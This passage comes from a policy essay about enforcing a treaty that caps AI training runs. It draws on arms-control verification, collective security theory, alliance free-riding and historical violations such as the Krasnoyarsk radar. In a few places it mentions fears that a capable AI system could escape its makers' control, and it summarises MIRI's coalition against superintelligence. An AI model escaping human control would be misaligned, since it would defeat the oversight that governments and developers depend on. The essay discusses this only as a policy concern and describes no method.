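| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | 1, without verification |

The last row contains cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Vaynman and Volpe call it the "dead zone" and expect AI to belong there. The only agreement in this row is the Biological Weapons Convention. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses outside weapons and power stations, so states could admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

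The pattern is suggestive, but the groups are small, and three of the 16 agreements in the third row were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. The dataset also excludes components such as microprocessors, so it does not cover AI computing, whose place has to be worked out by analogy.

A cap on training applies to both military and civilian work, so inspectors do not have to tell them apart. They do have to tell a large training run from other computing that can use the same chips. Integration is high and still rising. A large data centre is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, but inspectors inside either one face many of the same problems.

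Its place can change, however. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military and civilian rockets from similar pads, and it rejected the inspections that American negotiators insisted on. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States could then drop its demand for inspections. Data centres could change in a similar way if operators built inference sites from pods like those in Lucid Computing's design. An inspector could then tell an inference site from a training site by the cabling alone. The sites would have to be cheap enough for operators to accept, and an undeclared site would not follow the design.

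Vaynman and Volpe suggest that if states cannot limit a technology, they should restrict how others use it, since they can observe harmful actions without inspecting laboratories. But they can respond only after the harm, which would be too late for governments that fear the creation of a dangerous model.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, negotiators disputed whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that proposed a ban on undeclared training runs, points out that no seismologist had calculated either number, although the dispute looked technical. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept, and each further inspection gave the other side another chance to spy.

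As an invented example, suppose instruments record 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14 percent chance. If better instruments reduce the unexplained tremors to 10, three visits have a 30 percent chance. Improving the instruments helps more here than adding four inspections, and it exposes no additional sites to foreigners. Members of an AI agreement could similarly make a small number of inspections more likely to find a violation by first ruling out most of the suspicious buildings from outside.

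A yearly quota also makes requesting a visit less of an accusation, because each state has a fixed number to use. The INF Treaty gave each side such a quota for listed sites, and both sides used it regularly, unlike the right of challenge inspection. A quota for unlisted sites would be harder to negotiate, because a rival could use its visits to tour military buildings.

Daley proposes that the data that prove compliance should be technically separable from everything else, a property he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on their promise to ignore what they should not see. At the mill, for instance, inspectors could photograph serial numbers with cameras that both sides had examined, and leave the memory cards in a sealed room. They would take away only a list of numbers that the state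 had reviewed with them.

Even narrow data can reveal a lot when a rival combines them with other sources. Regular reports of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems may extract more from stored reports than current ones. A state that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more fearful. Researchers studying how to disclose as little as possible have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown the approach works for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

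He therefore wants the two sides to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. The scientists who prepared the verification system for the nuclear test ban did this for two decades. AI negotiators would need much shorter rounds of testing.

### Reasons to keep a violation quiet

A government that is convinced of a violation may still decide not to publish it. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* describes an enforcer that learns one state has broken the rules and must choose whether to tell another. Publicity can pressure the violator, but the other state may also conclude that cheating is common and carries little disgrace, or that it needs the forbidden weapon to defend itself.

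The table uses invented values to show the enforcer's choice. The enforcer gains 1 for each state that complies and loses 0.1 if it hides the evidence.

| Situation | Value of publishing | Value of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| The violator would stop if exposed | 2 | 0.9 |
| The violator would continue, and the other state would copy it | 0 | 0.9 |
| The violator would continue, but the other state would not copy it | 1 | 0.9 |

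The enforcer gains from silence only in the second situation, and only if the other state remains unsure what happened. Carnegie and Carson show that the enforcer always publishes if the other state can work out the truth for itself. Frequent concealment also harms the agreement, because members begin to suspect unannounced violations.

Declassified documents suggest that American officials reasoned in a similar way. They concealed what they knew about nuclear programmes in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In these cases they doubted pressure would work and feared other states would follow. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, considered public knowledge of an Israeli bomb almost as dangerous as the bomb itself. They publicised South Korea's programme, which they thought they could stop, and Brazil's, which they could not stop but expected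 few states to copy.

The choice between publicizing the mill and keeping it secret depends on whether exposure would end the run. If the chips depend on foreign spare parts, publicity could help cut off the supply. If the state can continue the run despite exposure, an announcement may lead other members to start large runs of their own. Secrecy may not last long, because commercial satellites and independent researchers could find the mill too.

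Governments also keep quiet about violations to protect an agreement they value. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says the US government is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to preserve the arms control process. The institute argues that this reluctance prolongs agreements at the expense of their integrity and of American security. The criticism is fair when silence replaces a response, but less so when officials spend a few weeks privately pressing the violator to stop.

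Publishing evidence can also expose its source. If only five people knew that chips had arrived at the mill on a certain night, publishing a report of the delivery would put the informant in danger. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to share such intelligence, and that an international organisation can help if it can use the intelligence without releasing it. According to a summary of their results, governments shared more with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing essential to effective verification, despite the risks to intelligence agencies and the organisation.

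An accused state cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* reports experts' criticism that the IAEA has no established process for showing secret evidence to the accused state or to the IAEA's own governing board. The experts also warn the agency against relying on intelligence it has not authenticated. In an AI agreement, accusers could use secret intelligence to decide where to look, then base the formal charge on commercial images, trade records and the inspection itself. The state could answer that evidence without learning who first reported the mill.

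### The timetable and the 145-day run

The table shows how far the invented state's 145-day run of 10^26 FLOP would get if training continued while the members took every step in turn. The 10 days for a reply, the time for the inspection and the 30 days for a final report follow the deadlines of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Days for this step | Days since the first question | FLOP completed since then |
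|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 10 | 10 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Consultation in a commission | 30 | 40 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Data request | 20 | 60 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Challenge inspection | 9 | 69 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Final report | 30 | 99 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| Decision by the members | 30 | 129 | 8.9 × 10^25 |

If the members asked their first question on the day training began, they would reach a decision 16 days before the run finished. If they needed 60 days to notice the run, as in the earlier example, it would finish on day 85 of the procedure, while the inspectors were still writing their report.

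Talking and writing take up most of this time, so members can save a great deal of it by carrying out steps in parallel. They could ask the question and demand the inspection on the same day, require a preliminary report within three days of the inspectors' departure, and vote within another week. The procedure would then take 19 days. Even if members took 60 days to notice the run, they would decide on day 79, with about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP completed and 66 days of training left. The run would still have exceeded a cap of 10^25 FLOP more than two months earlier.

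A fast procedure gives an innocent state less time to explain and diplomats less time to find a quiet solution. Members could reserve the fast procedure for signs of a large installation and use the slower one for late declarations and disputes about counting. If inspectors found chips at the mill and the state claimed that the chips only served users, the inspectors could also seal the power supply until the members voted, so that no training could continue in the meantime. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, thirty idle days would cost the owner about $29 million, which the other members could promise to repay if the claim proved true.

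## Joint action when states see the threat differently

Under the fast procedure, members would vote on the suspected run at the mill 19 days after their first question. The vote changes little unless enough of them then do something costly, such as stopping deliveries of chips and spare parts. Governments that have read the same inspection report may still disagree about how dangerous the run is, who should pay to stop it, and whether stopping it is worth a quarrel with the state behind it. The theory of collective security deals with similar disagreements about war.

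### What collective security asks of its members

Under a balance of power, a state opposes whoever threatens it and can ignore other quarrels. Woodrow Wilson and other supporters of a League of Nations hoped to replace this with a system in which an attack on any member counts as an attack on all, and the members respond automatically with overwhelming force. Inis Claude, a leading scholar of the idea, observed that such a system "assumes the lonely aggressor", perhaps with an accomplice or two, against everybody else.

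Members commit to renouncing force as a way of changing the existing order, treating every other member's security as their own concern, and trusting the others to do the same. In an agreement on training, members would accept the limits, respond to a hidden run even if it hardly threatened them, and trust the others enough to stop their own large runs.

In *Claude*, a set of reading notes on one of his chapters, peixian lists further conditions. The system must work against any aggressor and for any victim. Every state should belong to it, there should be several great powers of similar strength, and states should be largely disarmed and economically dependent on one another. Advanced AI meets the condition of economic dependence fairly well, since even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make its chips. It meets the condition of several similar powers poorly,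 because only two countries lead.

Charles and Clifford Kupchan made the best-known case for collective security after the Cold War. They argued that it deters better than a balance of power because an aggressor expects to face far superior force rather than a roughly equal opponent. They used the term for a range of arrangements, from the ideal of a binding commitment by all members to respond to aggression anywhere, to a concert in which a few great powers coordinate informally. They acknowledged the ideal's flaws and recommended a concert for Europe. Claude was more pessimistic, and wrote in 1992 that he had long ago stopped believing anyone could put the full theory into practice.

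### Objections and replies

Collective security needs a large majority of states to accept the existing order, and it exists to deal with the few that break the rules. A common objection, that it is feasible only when it is unnecessary, overlooks this. The objection assumes that either all states accept the order, leaving nobody to act against, or they will not act together. Even John Mearsheimer, a realist and one of the sharpest critics of collective security, considers the objection unfair.

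Mearsheimer's own criticism is that the theory requires states to trust one another but does not explain how they can when each has weapons and none can be sure what the others intend. He also lists nine requirements that states must meet before they can confront an aggressor together. All nine have counterparts in an agreement on AI training.

| Requirement | Difficulty in the case of a hidden run |
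|---|---|
| Identify the aggressor | The evidence from the mill also fits innocent uses |
| Agree that all aggression is wrong | The state may say that its model is for medicine or defence |
| Act against friends | Allies of the accused state will look for reasons to wait |
| Work with old enemies | American and Chinese officials would have to share intelligence |
| Divide the burden | Each member would prefer others to give up trade |
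| Respond quickly | A run of 10^26 FLOP takes the invented state 145 days |
| Accept wider involvement in local disputes | Distant members must join a quarrel they could have avoided |
| Commit in advance | Parliaments will want to decide each case themselves |
| Be ready to use force | Governments that joined to avoid a conflict may shrink from one |

Kuwait is the usual comparison for how quickly states can act together. The United States needed more than six months to assemble the coalition that drove Iraq out in 1991, and the hypothetical state would have finished its training run within that time.

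Betts (1992), another early critic, doubted in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?* that concerts offer much of an escape from balance-of-power politics, since maintaining a balance of power remained an important object of the Concert of Europe. Other critics, as Rendall (2002) recounts in *Concerts and Collective Security*, warned that collective security might make states too complacent to balance against an aggressor in time. A member of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if it trusted the others to stop any dangerous training run and neglected its own defences against AI-enabled attacks.

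Some defenders of institutions replied with historical evidence. Ruggie (1995) pointed to the years after 1945, when American policymakers pursued institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification despite opposition from realists. Others replied that they had never defended collective security in Wilson's ideal form. They expect states to cooperate only where they have substantial common interests, and think rules can then make cheating less attractive. States that will deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating. Rules can also link issues, so that a state that cheats also loses trade. Monitoring gives the victims early warning, and standing procedures save them from negotiating each response from scratch.

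These replies suit an AI agreement better than Wilson's theory does, because inspections and chip accounts partly replace trust. But they do not answer Mearsheimer's second objection, which is about relative gains. A state may refuse a bargain that benefits it if the bargain benefits a rival more, because the rival can turn the difference into military strength. Even perfect verification does not remove this worry. If a cap on training froze an American lead, China could still want to leave the agreement even if it were certain that nobody was cheating.

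### The threshold for acting

A simple rule shows how members with different beliefs and interests decide. Let p be a government's estimate of the probability that the state is violating the agreement. Acting against an innocent state costs C, in lost trade, compensation and credibility. Failing to act against a guilty one costs L, the harm that the run does. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of waiting is p × L, so the government should act if

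p > C / (C + L)

If L is four times C, the threshold is 20 percent. The three assessors of the mill ended at 9, 34 and 71 percent because they began with different beliefs about the state. The table gives their expected costs in units of C.

| Belief in a violation | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.91 | 0.36 | Wait |
| 34% | 0.66 | 1.36 | Act |
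| 71% | 0.29 | 2.84 | Act |

Two of the three governments would act, but a response that needs all three fails. A single government with their average belief, 38 percent, would act, however, because that is almost twice the threshold.

More evidence might help the three states agree. It will not help much if they differ over L, because they could all accept 34 percent as the right figure and still expect different amounts of harm from the run.

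| Loss from failing to act | Threshold | Decision at 34% | Decision at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 C | 67% | Wait | Wait |
| C | 50% | Wait | Act |
| 2 C | 33% | Act | Act |
| 4 C | 20% | Act | Act |
| 20 C | 5% | Act | Act |

If an inspection raised the shared estimate to 60 percent, one more government would act, but the one that expects the least harm would still wait. Governments can also differ in C, the cost of acting wrongly. If a country sells a large part of its exports to the accused state, that cost might be three times as high. With L unchanged at 4, its threshold would be 3/7, or 43 percent, so it would wait at an estimate of 34 percent even though it feared the run as much as its neighbours did.

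The rule assumes that acting works and costs nothing when the state is guilty. In reality one member's participation may make little difference. Let Δ be the amount by which it raises the chance of stopping the run. The threshold is then

p > C / (C + Δ × L)

Suppose the three governments together would certainly stop the run, any two would have a 40 percent chance, and one alone would have a 5 percent chance. After the most trusting government declines, the middle one can raise the most suspicious one's chance of success by only 35 percentage points. With L at four times C, the middle government's threshold rises from 20 to 42 percent, above its estimate of 34 percent, so it drops out. The last government then faces a threshold of 83 percent and drops out too, although both would have acted if the first had joined. If two governments could have stopped the run on their own, the middle one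 would have stayed in.

### Free-riding

In that last case the third government would have had no reason to join, because the others would stop the run without it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives the classic model of this problem. Security against a common danger is a public good, because once an alliance provides it, every member benefits regardless of how much each contributed. Each member therefore contributes only until another unit of security is worth no more to it than the unit costs, and ignores the benefit to the others.

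Suppose two members of an AI agreement can buy monitoring at a price of 1 per unit. The nth unit is worth 10/n to the more worried state and 5/n to the other. Alone, the first would buy 10 units and the second 5. Together they still have only 10, because after the first state buys those, an eleventh is worth less than its price to either of them. The more worried state pays for all 10 units but gets only two-thirds of the benefit. The nth unit is worth 15/n to the two states combined, so they should have bought 15. In Olson and Zeckhauser's fuller model, a state that gets free security has more money to spend on everything, including some security of its own, so the division of costs is less extreme but still lopsided.

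Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on the 14 NATO members that had armed forces, using figures for 1964. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7 percent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that it was also raising forces to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a purpose unrelated to NATO. The sample is small, but Portugal's spending fits the theory, because states pay more readily for things that also serve their own interests.

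An alliance may therefore work tolerably well even when its members distrust one another, because suspicious allies keep larger forces for their own protection and the alliance benefits. The search for hidden training runs benefits in the same way, since Washington and Beijing will pay for satellites and spies to watch each other whether or not any treaty exists. Trade restrictions against a proven violator are harder to obtain because they bring little private benefit to the state that imposes them.

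The theory has an exception in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, when states may keep up their own efforts even as their allies do more. Britain did so between 1941 and 1944 while the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. Free-riding on an AI agreement might likewise fade if governments came to see a prohibited training run as a threat to their survival.

### Passing the buck and following an ally

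A government can also hold back in the hope that another will bear most of the burden of a confrontation. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this buck-passing and contrast it with chain-ganging, in which states follow a reckless ally into war because its defeat would threaten their own survival. They attribute the difference to whether leaders believed military technology favoured attack or defence. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attack had the advantage and that an ally could collapse quickly, so they committed themselves to their allies unconditionally. Before 1939, they thought that defence had the advantage, so Britain and France each believed they had time to let another state confront Germany first.

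Both beliefs were mistaken, and governments could make similar mistakes about AI because nobody knows how much a lead is worth. If governments believe they can catch up with a hidden model later, they will tend to let others confront the state that trained it. If they believe a lead of a few months is decisive, they may follow the first accuser before anyone has checked the mill. The analogy has firmer support for the first pattern than for the second, which is known as chain-ganging. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011), an extensive critique in *International Studies Quarterly*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it.

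Glenn Snyder (not Jack Snyder) described the dilemma from an ally's point of view. An ally may fear both abandonment, where its partner doesn't help when needed, and entrapment, where its partner drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If Japan or South Korea firmly supported an American accusation about the mill, it would strengthen its claim on American protection but might face Chinese retaliation in a dispute it would rather have avoided. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects US-Chinese rivalry to leave American allies in the region less room to hedge.

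How a government judges such risks depends on whom it considers threatening. Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states form alliances against threats rather than against power alone, and that they judge a threat by a country's strength, its proximity, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. The same 20,000 chips would therefore alarm a neighbour with a border dispute far more than a distant trading partner.

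Some states may even move closer to the violator. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) reports that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance against a growing threat, while practitioners have long expected them to bandwagon, or join the stronger side. A small country that thought the hidden model would soon lead the world might prefer early access to it over helping to punish its owner.

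### What governments fear from AI

Governments disagree about what the agreement would protect them from. Four views are common, and each implies a different L. Some people fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape the control of its makers, whoever they are. Others fear that a rival will gain military or political dominance. A third group fears that its country will fall behind in an important industry. Some officials think that the dangers are largely imaginary.

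Official statements from 2025 and 2026 show signs of all four views. Xi Jinping's remark in Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control reflects the first, at least officially. Washington's repeated tightening of chip exports to China reflects the second. The economic side of the third appears in President Trump's objection to rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and in Premier Li Qiang's warning in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Vice-President Vance came closer to the fourth in Paris in February 2025, when he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Public statements are weak evidence of what a government believes, and one government can hold several of these views at once, in different ministries or even in the same speech.

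In the table, the values of L are invented and all governments put the chance of a violation at 34 percent.

| Main belief | L in units of C | Threshold | If a rival is suspected | If a friend is suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may escape control | 20 | 5% | Act | Act |
| A rival may dominate | 4 for a rival, 0.5 for a friend | 20% or 67% | Act | Wait |
| The economy may fall behind | 1 | 50% | Wait | Wait |
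| The danger is imaginary | 0.1 | 91% | Wait | Wait |

Only the first belief leads a state to act against any violator, as Claude's theory requires. A government that fears dominance will support enforcement against its rivals but excuse violations by its friends, so an agreement whose members joined for that reason is in effect two alliances with a shared set of rules.

Experts also disagree about where the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies, as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) do in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. AGI usually means a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people.

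Sarah Kreps attributes the danger to the long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, and thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. On her view, the secrecy of the run at the mill would matter more than its size, and a duty to declare runs would address much of the danger. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety, a view that gives more support to a cap.

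James Fearon argues that AGI would neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He therefore sees less at stake in a contest between great powers, and worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies. A government that agreed with him would ask who could get hold of the hidden model.

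Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, he may be wrong about how states will behave. As Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe a rival's AGI can do. A government convinced that the model at the mill would soon neutralise its nuclear forces might attack the site first.

### A coalition against superintelligence

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a grave enough danger overrides these divisions. It compares its proposed halt to a defensive military coalition formed to defeat an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. On this view, the United States and China could act together without liking or trusting each other, provided both saw superintelligence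 as the greater threat.

MIRI prefers this comparison to the usual one with nuclear nonproliferation. A nonproliferation agreement keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to more countries and to terrorists, but lets those who already have it keep it. MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating the technology. An ordinary defence pact also fits poorly, because it works by deterring an attack. MIRI expects some powerful actors to find the promised wealth and power too tempting to be deterred, so the coalition would have to make superintelligence impossible to build. MIRI's preferred comparison also prepares people for the expense. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output, though MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

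Olson and Zeckhauser's exception supports this argument, since allies stop economising at each other's expense when they face mortal danger. The action rule supports it too, because a government can have reason to act without being convinced of the danger. Suppose superintelligence would cause a loss of 100 C and a government puts the chance that a prohibited run would lead to it at only 5 percent. The expected loss is 5 C and the threshold for action is 17 percent, low enough for the middle assessor to act. MIRI's own scenario is of this kind, since one of the two powers is fairly confident of the danger and the other is doubtful enough to pause.

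But the 5 percent has to apply to this particular run. At 10^26 FLOP, the hypothetical state's model would use a fifth of the training compute in Epoch AI's largest estimate for an existing model. A doubtful government might put the chance that the run ends in catastrophe at a hundredth of 1 percent. The expected loss would then be 0.01 C and the threshold 99 percent. The government could still act to preserve the agreement, which is a sensible reason but much less urgent than an invading army.

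The historical cases also differ from a halt in that Persia, Germany and Japan were visible enemies outside the coalition, and several of the alliances formed only after an attack. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded. According to MIRI, waiting for superintelligence to attack would be fatal, so a coalition for a halt would have to form based on a forecast. MIRI acknowledges that critics may find the threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat, and expects the threat to become clearer with time.

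The history of great-power concerts gives similar grounds for doubt. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis, 1985) finds that concerts tend to form after large wars against a state that sought to dominate the others, which change what states expect to gain from rivalry and cooperation. AI has produced no comparable shock. Modern history has only three examples of concerts, and the two that followed the world wars lasted about a year each.

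The most serious weakness of comparing MIRI's coalition to the Allies is that whoever builds the superintelligence it opposes may well be a member. The Allies fought an outside enemy, but a coalition against superintelligence has to watch its own members and punish those that cheat, so it faces the same difficulties as collective security. The comparison explains why rivals might sign the agreement, but it is less useful for predicting what they would do when one of them came under suspicion.

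### States outside the agreement

Claude's theory calls for universal membership, partly because a state that stays out can grow stronger while the members restrain themselves. MIRI argues in a separate post that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker". The members would need to include the United States, China and the countries that control the supply of advanced chips, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Outsiders would get no new chips or chipmaking machines, and their existing ones would gradually wear out. Members could not lend outsiders computing power or help them with forbidden research.

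This replaces the superior armies of the original theory with control over a narrow supply chain. It also weakens the free-rider problem. Protection from superintelligence is a public good that outsiders enjoy without contributing, but the coalition can withhold other benefits. Under MIRI's proposal, members would get access to supervised computing for useful applications, poorer members would get technical assistance, and the coalition would ban imports of AI services from states that stay out. The largest economies would pay for most of the early monitoring. Olson and Zeckhauser predict this unequal division, but MIRI accepts it from the start to attract smaller states.

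The argument is persuasive when applied to a country with few chips and no factories. MIRI also acknowledges that it could fail in several ways. A few researchers who moved abroad could greatly strengthen an outside programme. Better algorithms might eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though MIRI thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. Members might also abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not certain they could stop an outsider in time. This resembles the unravelling among the three governments, except that those who drop out begin large runs of their own. And a country that already has 20,000 chips, like the invented state, can finish its run long before they wear out.

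Other proposals also do not require universal membership. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join for commercial reasons, such as access to government customers. These private benefits should reduce free-riding, but the cartel would not limit the size of training runs.

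Charles Kupchan and Richard Haass have proposed a concert of six members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Aspenia Online quotes them as basing inclusion on power and influence "rather than values or regime type". That principle would include both leading AI powers. For a limit on training, though, the list has a gap because it omits Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the advanced processors and much of the memory.

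### When the suspect is a leading power

The hypothetical state discussed so far could have been a medium-sized country. If it is the United States or China, the other members no longer have overwhelming power, and the aggressor is not isolated. It has allies, nuclear weapons, and large markets that other countries depend on. If Fearon is right, no lead in AI would make it safe to seize that state's hardware by force.

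Supply chain controls would also work better against China than against the United States. If China broke the rules, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could keep withholding chips and chipmaking machines, as they partly do already, although China's own production would soften the effect. If the United States broke them, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that designs most of the chips and guarantees much of their security. It is hard to imagine either doing so at 34 percent, or even at 71.

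This affects the rule for acting mainly through C. Suppose that wrongly accusing a great power does ten times as much harm as before, because it might lead to a trade war or a military crisis. C rises to 10 while L stays at 4, so the threshold becomes 10/14, or about 71 percent, and even the most suspicious assessor would be undecided. A government that fears superintelligence enough to set L at 100 would still act at any probability above about 9 percent. Near that threshold, about ten of every eleven confrontations would be with an innocent power, and the government's allies would have good reason to fear entrapment.

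Kenneth Waltz, whose work Christensen and Snyder extend, argues that a superpower cannot pass the buck when the other superpower is the threat, because no smaller state could take its place. By this logic, the United States would have to respond if China were hiding a training run, and China would have to do the same if the United States were. But this would again be a balance of power between the two, and the agreement's smaller members would mostly watch. The strongest threat that either power could make without using force would be to resume its own large runs. That threat might deter a violation if the other side expected to lose the resulting race. But carrying it out after a violation would end the limits that the agreement was meant to preserve.

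## Four past violations and how coalitions answered them

Governments may hesitate to act against the invented state because they doubt the evidence about the mill, or because they believe it but have little to gain from acting. Four past violations are documented well enough to compare how long each problem delayed a response: Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, North Korea's undeclared plutonium, and Russia's 9M729 missile.

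### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. The violation was obvious without inspectors. The two countries had been in dispute since a clash at Wal Wal in December 1934, and a week before the invasion the League's Council had set up a committee to report on the facts. According to TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions*, the League met on 5 October and ruled six days later that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. Fifty states voted for the ruling and only Italy voted against it. Albania, Austria and Hungary abstained; each either depended on Italy or shared its government's ideology.

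Italy claimed that Ethiopia had provoked the war and did not deserve the protection of League membership because it still tolerated slavery. Few governments accepted this, but most did not feel threatened by the invasion. Britain and France, which led the League, were more afraid of Germany and hoped to keep Mussolini as a partner against Hitler.

A committee of members drew up the sanctions. On 19 October it adopted an embargo on certain exports to Italy (the text is in the Irish Statute Book). Other measures stopped loans to Italy and imports from it. They took effect on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion. According to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*, the sanctions did not cover oil or coal.

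Austria and Hungary refused to take part. Romania's foreign minister, Nicolae Titulescu, wanted the League to penalise them, according to *Embargo on Key Products to Italy*, a press report from Geneva in Papers Past. The committee only forbade them to profiteer. It also considered having members buy less from non-member countries that took over the members' trade with Italy. Britain's Anthony Eden supported this, but the committee dropped any reference to non-members.

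Historians still ask whether a stricter embargo would have stopped the war. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) uses the Italian industrial census of 1937–38 to estimate how much coal the country needed. It concludes that Italian industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept delivering, but that Italy was vulnerable to an oil embargo that included the heavy residues left from refining. An earlier working paper, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, argued that the effect of an oil embargo depended on the United States, which did not belong to the League.

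Britain and France preferred to avoid an oil embargo. TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* describes how their foreign ministries worked on a compromise peace that would make one unnecessary. The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, went to Paris on 7 December to complete the plan. The terms leaked to the French press, and Hoare lost his post after an uproar in Britain, but the League never added oil to its sanctions.

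Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, seven months after the invasion began, and the League lifted its sanctions on 15 July. According to EBSCO, Mussolini had used the sanctions to rally Italians behind the war by blaming Italy's economic hardship on the countries that imposed them.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. A similar radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors for a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. The treaty allowed radars for tracking objects in space to be built anywhere.

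In July 1983 an American satellite detected a new radar ten storeys high near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar was about 750 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced away from it, across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft.

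President Reagan told Congress in a January 1984 report that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). A second report in February 1985, 19 months after the discovery, called it a definite violation, according to a press article of the time (*Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*).

The American government was right about the violation but probably wrong about the motive. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence, but in June 1986 CIA analysts reported that the radar would close a gap in the early-warning network, and that the Soviet government had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. Hoffman considers this accurate in *The Glasnost tours* (2010). Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) gives a similar account, drawn from a book by two former Soviet arms control experts.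 A permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence ministry and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk. Space tracking was a cover story, though not entirely false.

Soviet officials knew that the radar broke the treaty. Katayev (1986), who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note of 24 December 1986 that building it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because the antenna faced inland. The Soviet government admitted the violation publicly almost three years later.

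The two governments spent those years bargaining. In September 1987 Moscow let members of Congress visit the site, where their group took more than a thousand photographs. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Secretary of State George Shultz a one-year halt in construction, but Shultz insisted that the radar come down. In November five senior Soviet officials recommended seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar. Their paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), also complained about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

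The Reagan administration had trouble deciding how to respond to its own finding. In a July 1988 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Colin Powell told Reagan that his advisers disagreed about whether to declare a material breach, which would let the United States suspend the treaty. Most thought the radar met the definition, but no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty or had a specific response to propose. Opponents argued that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Twenty senators wanted Reagan to declare one anyway.

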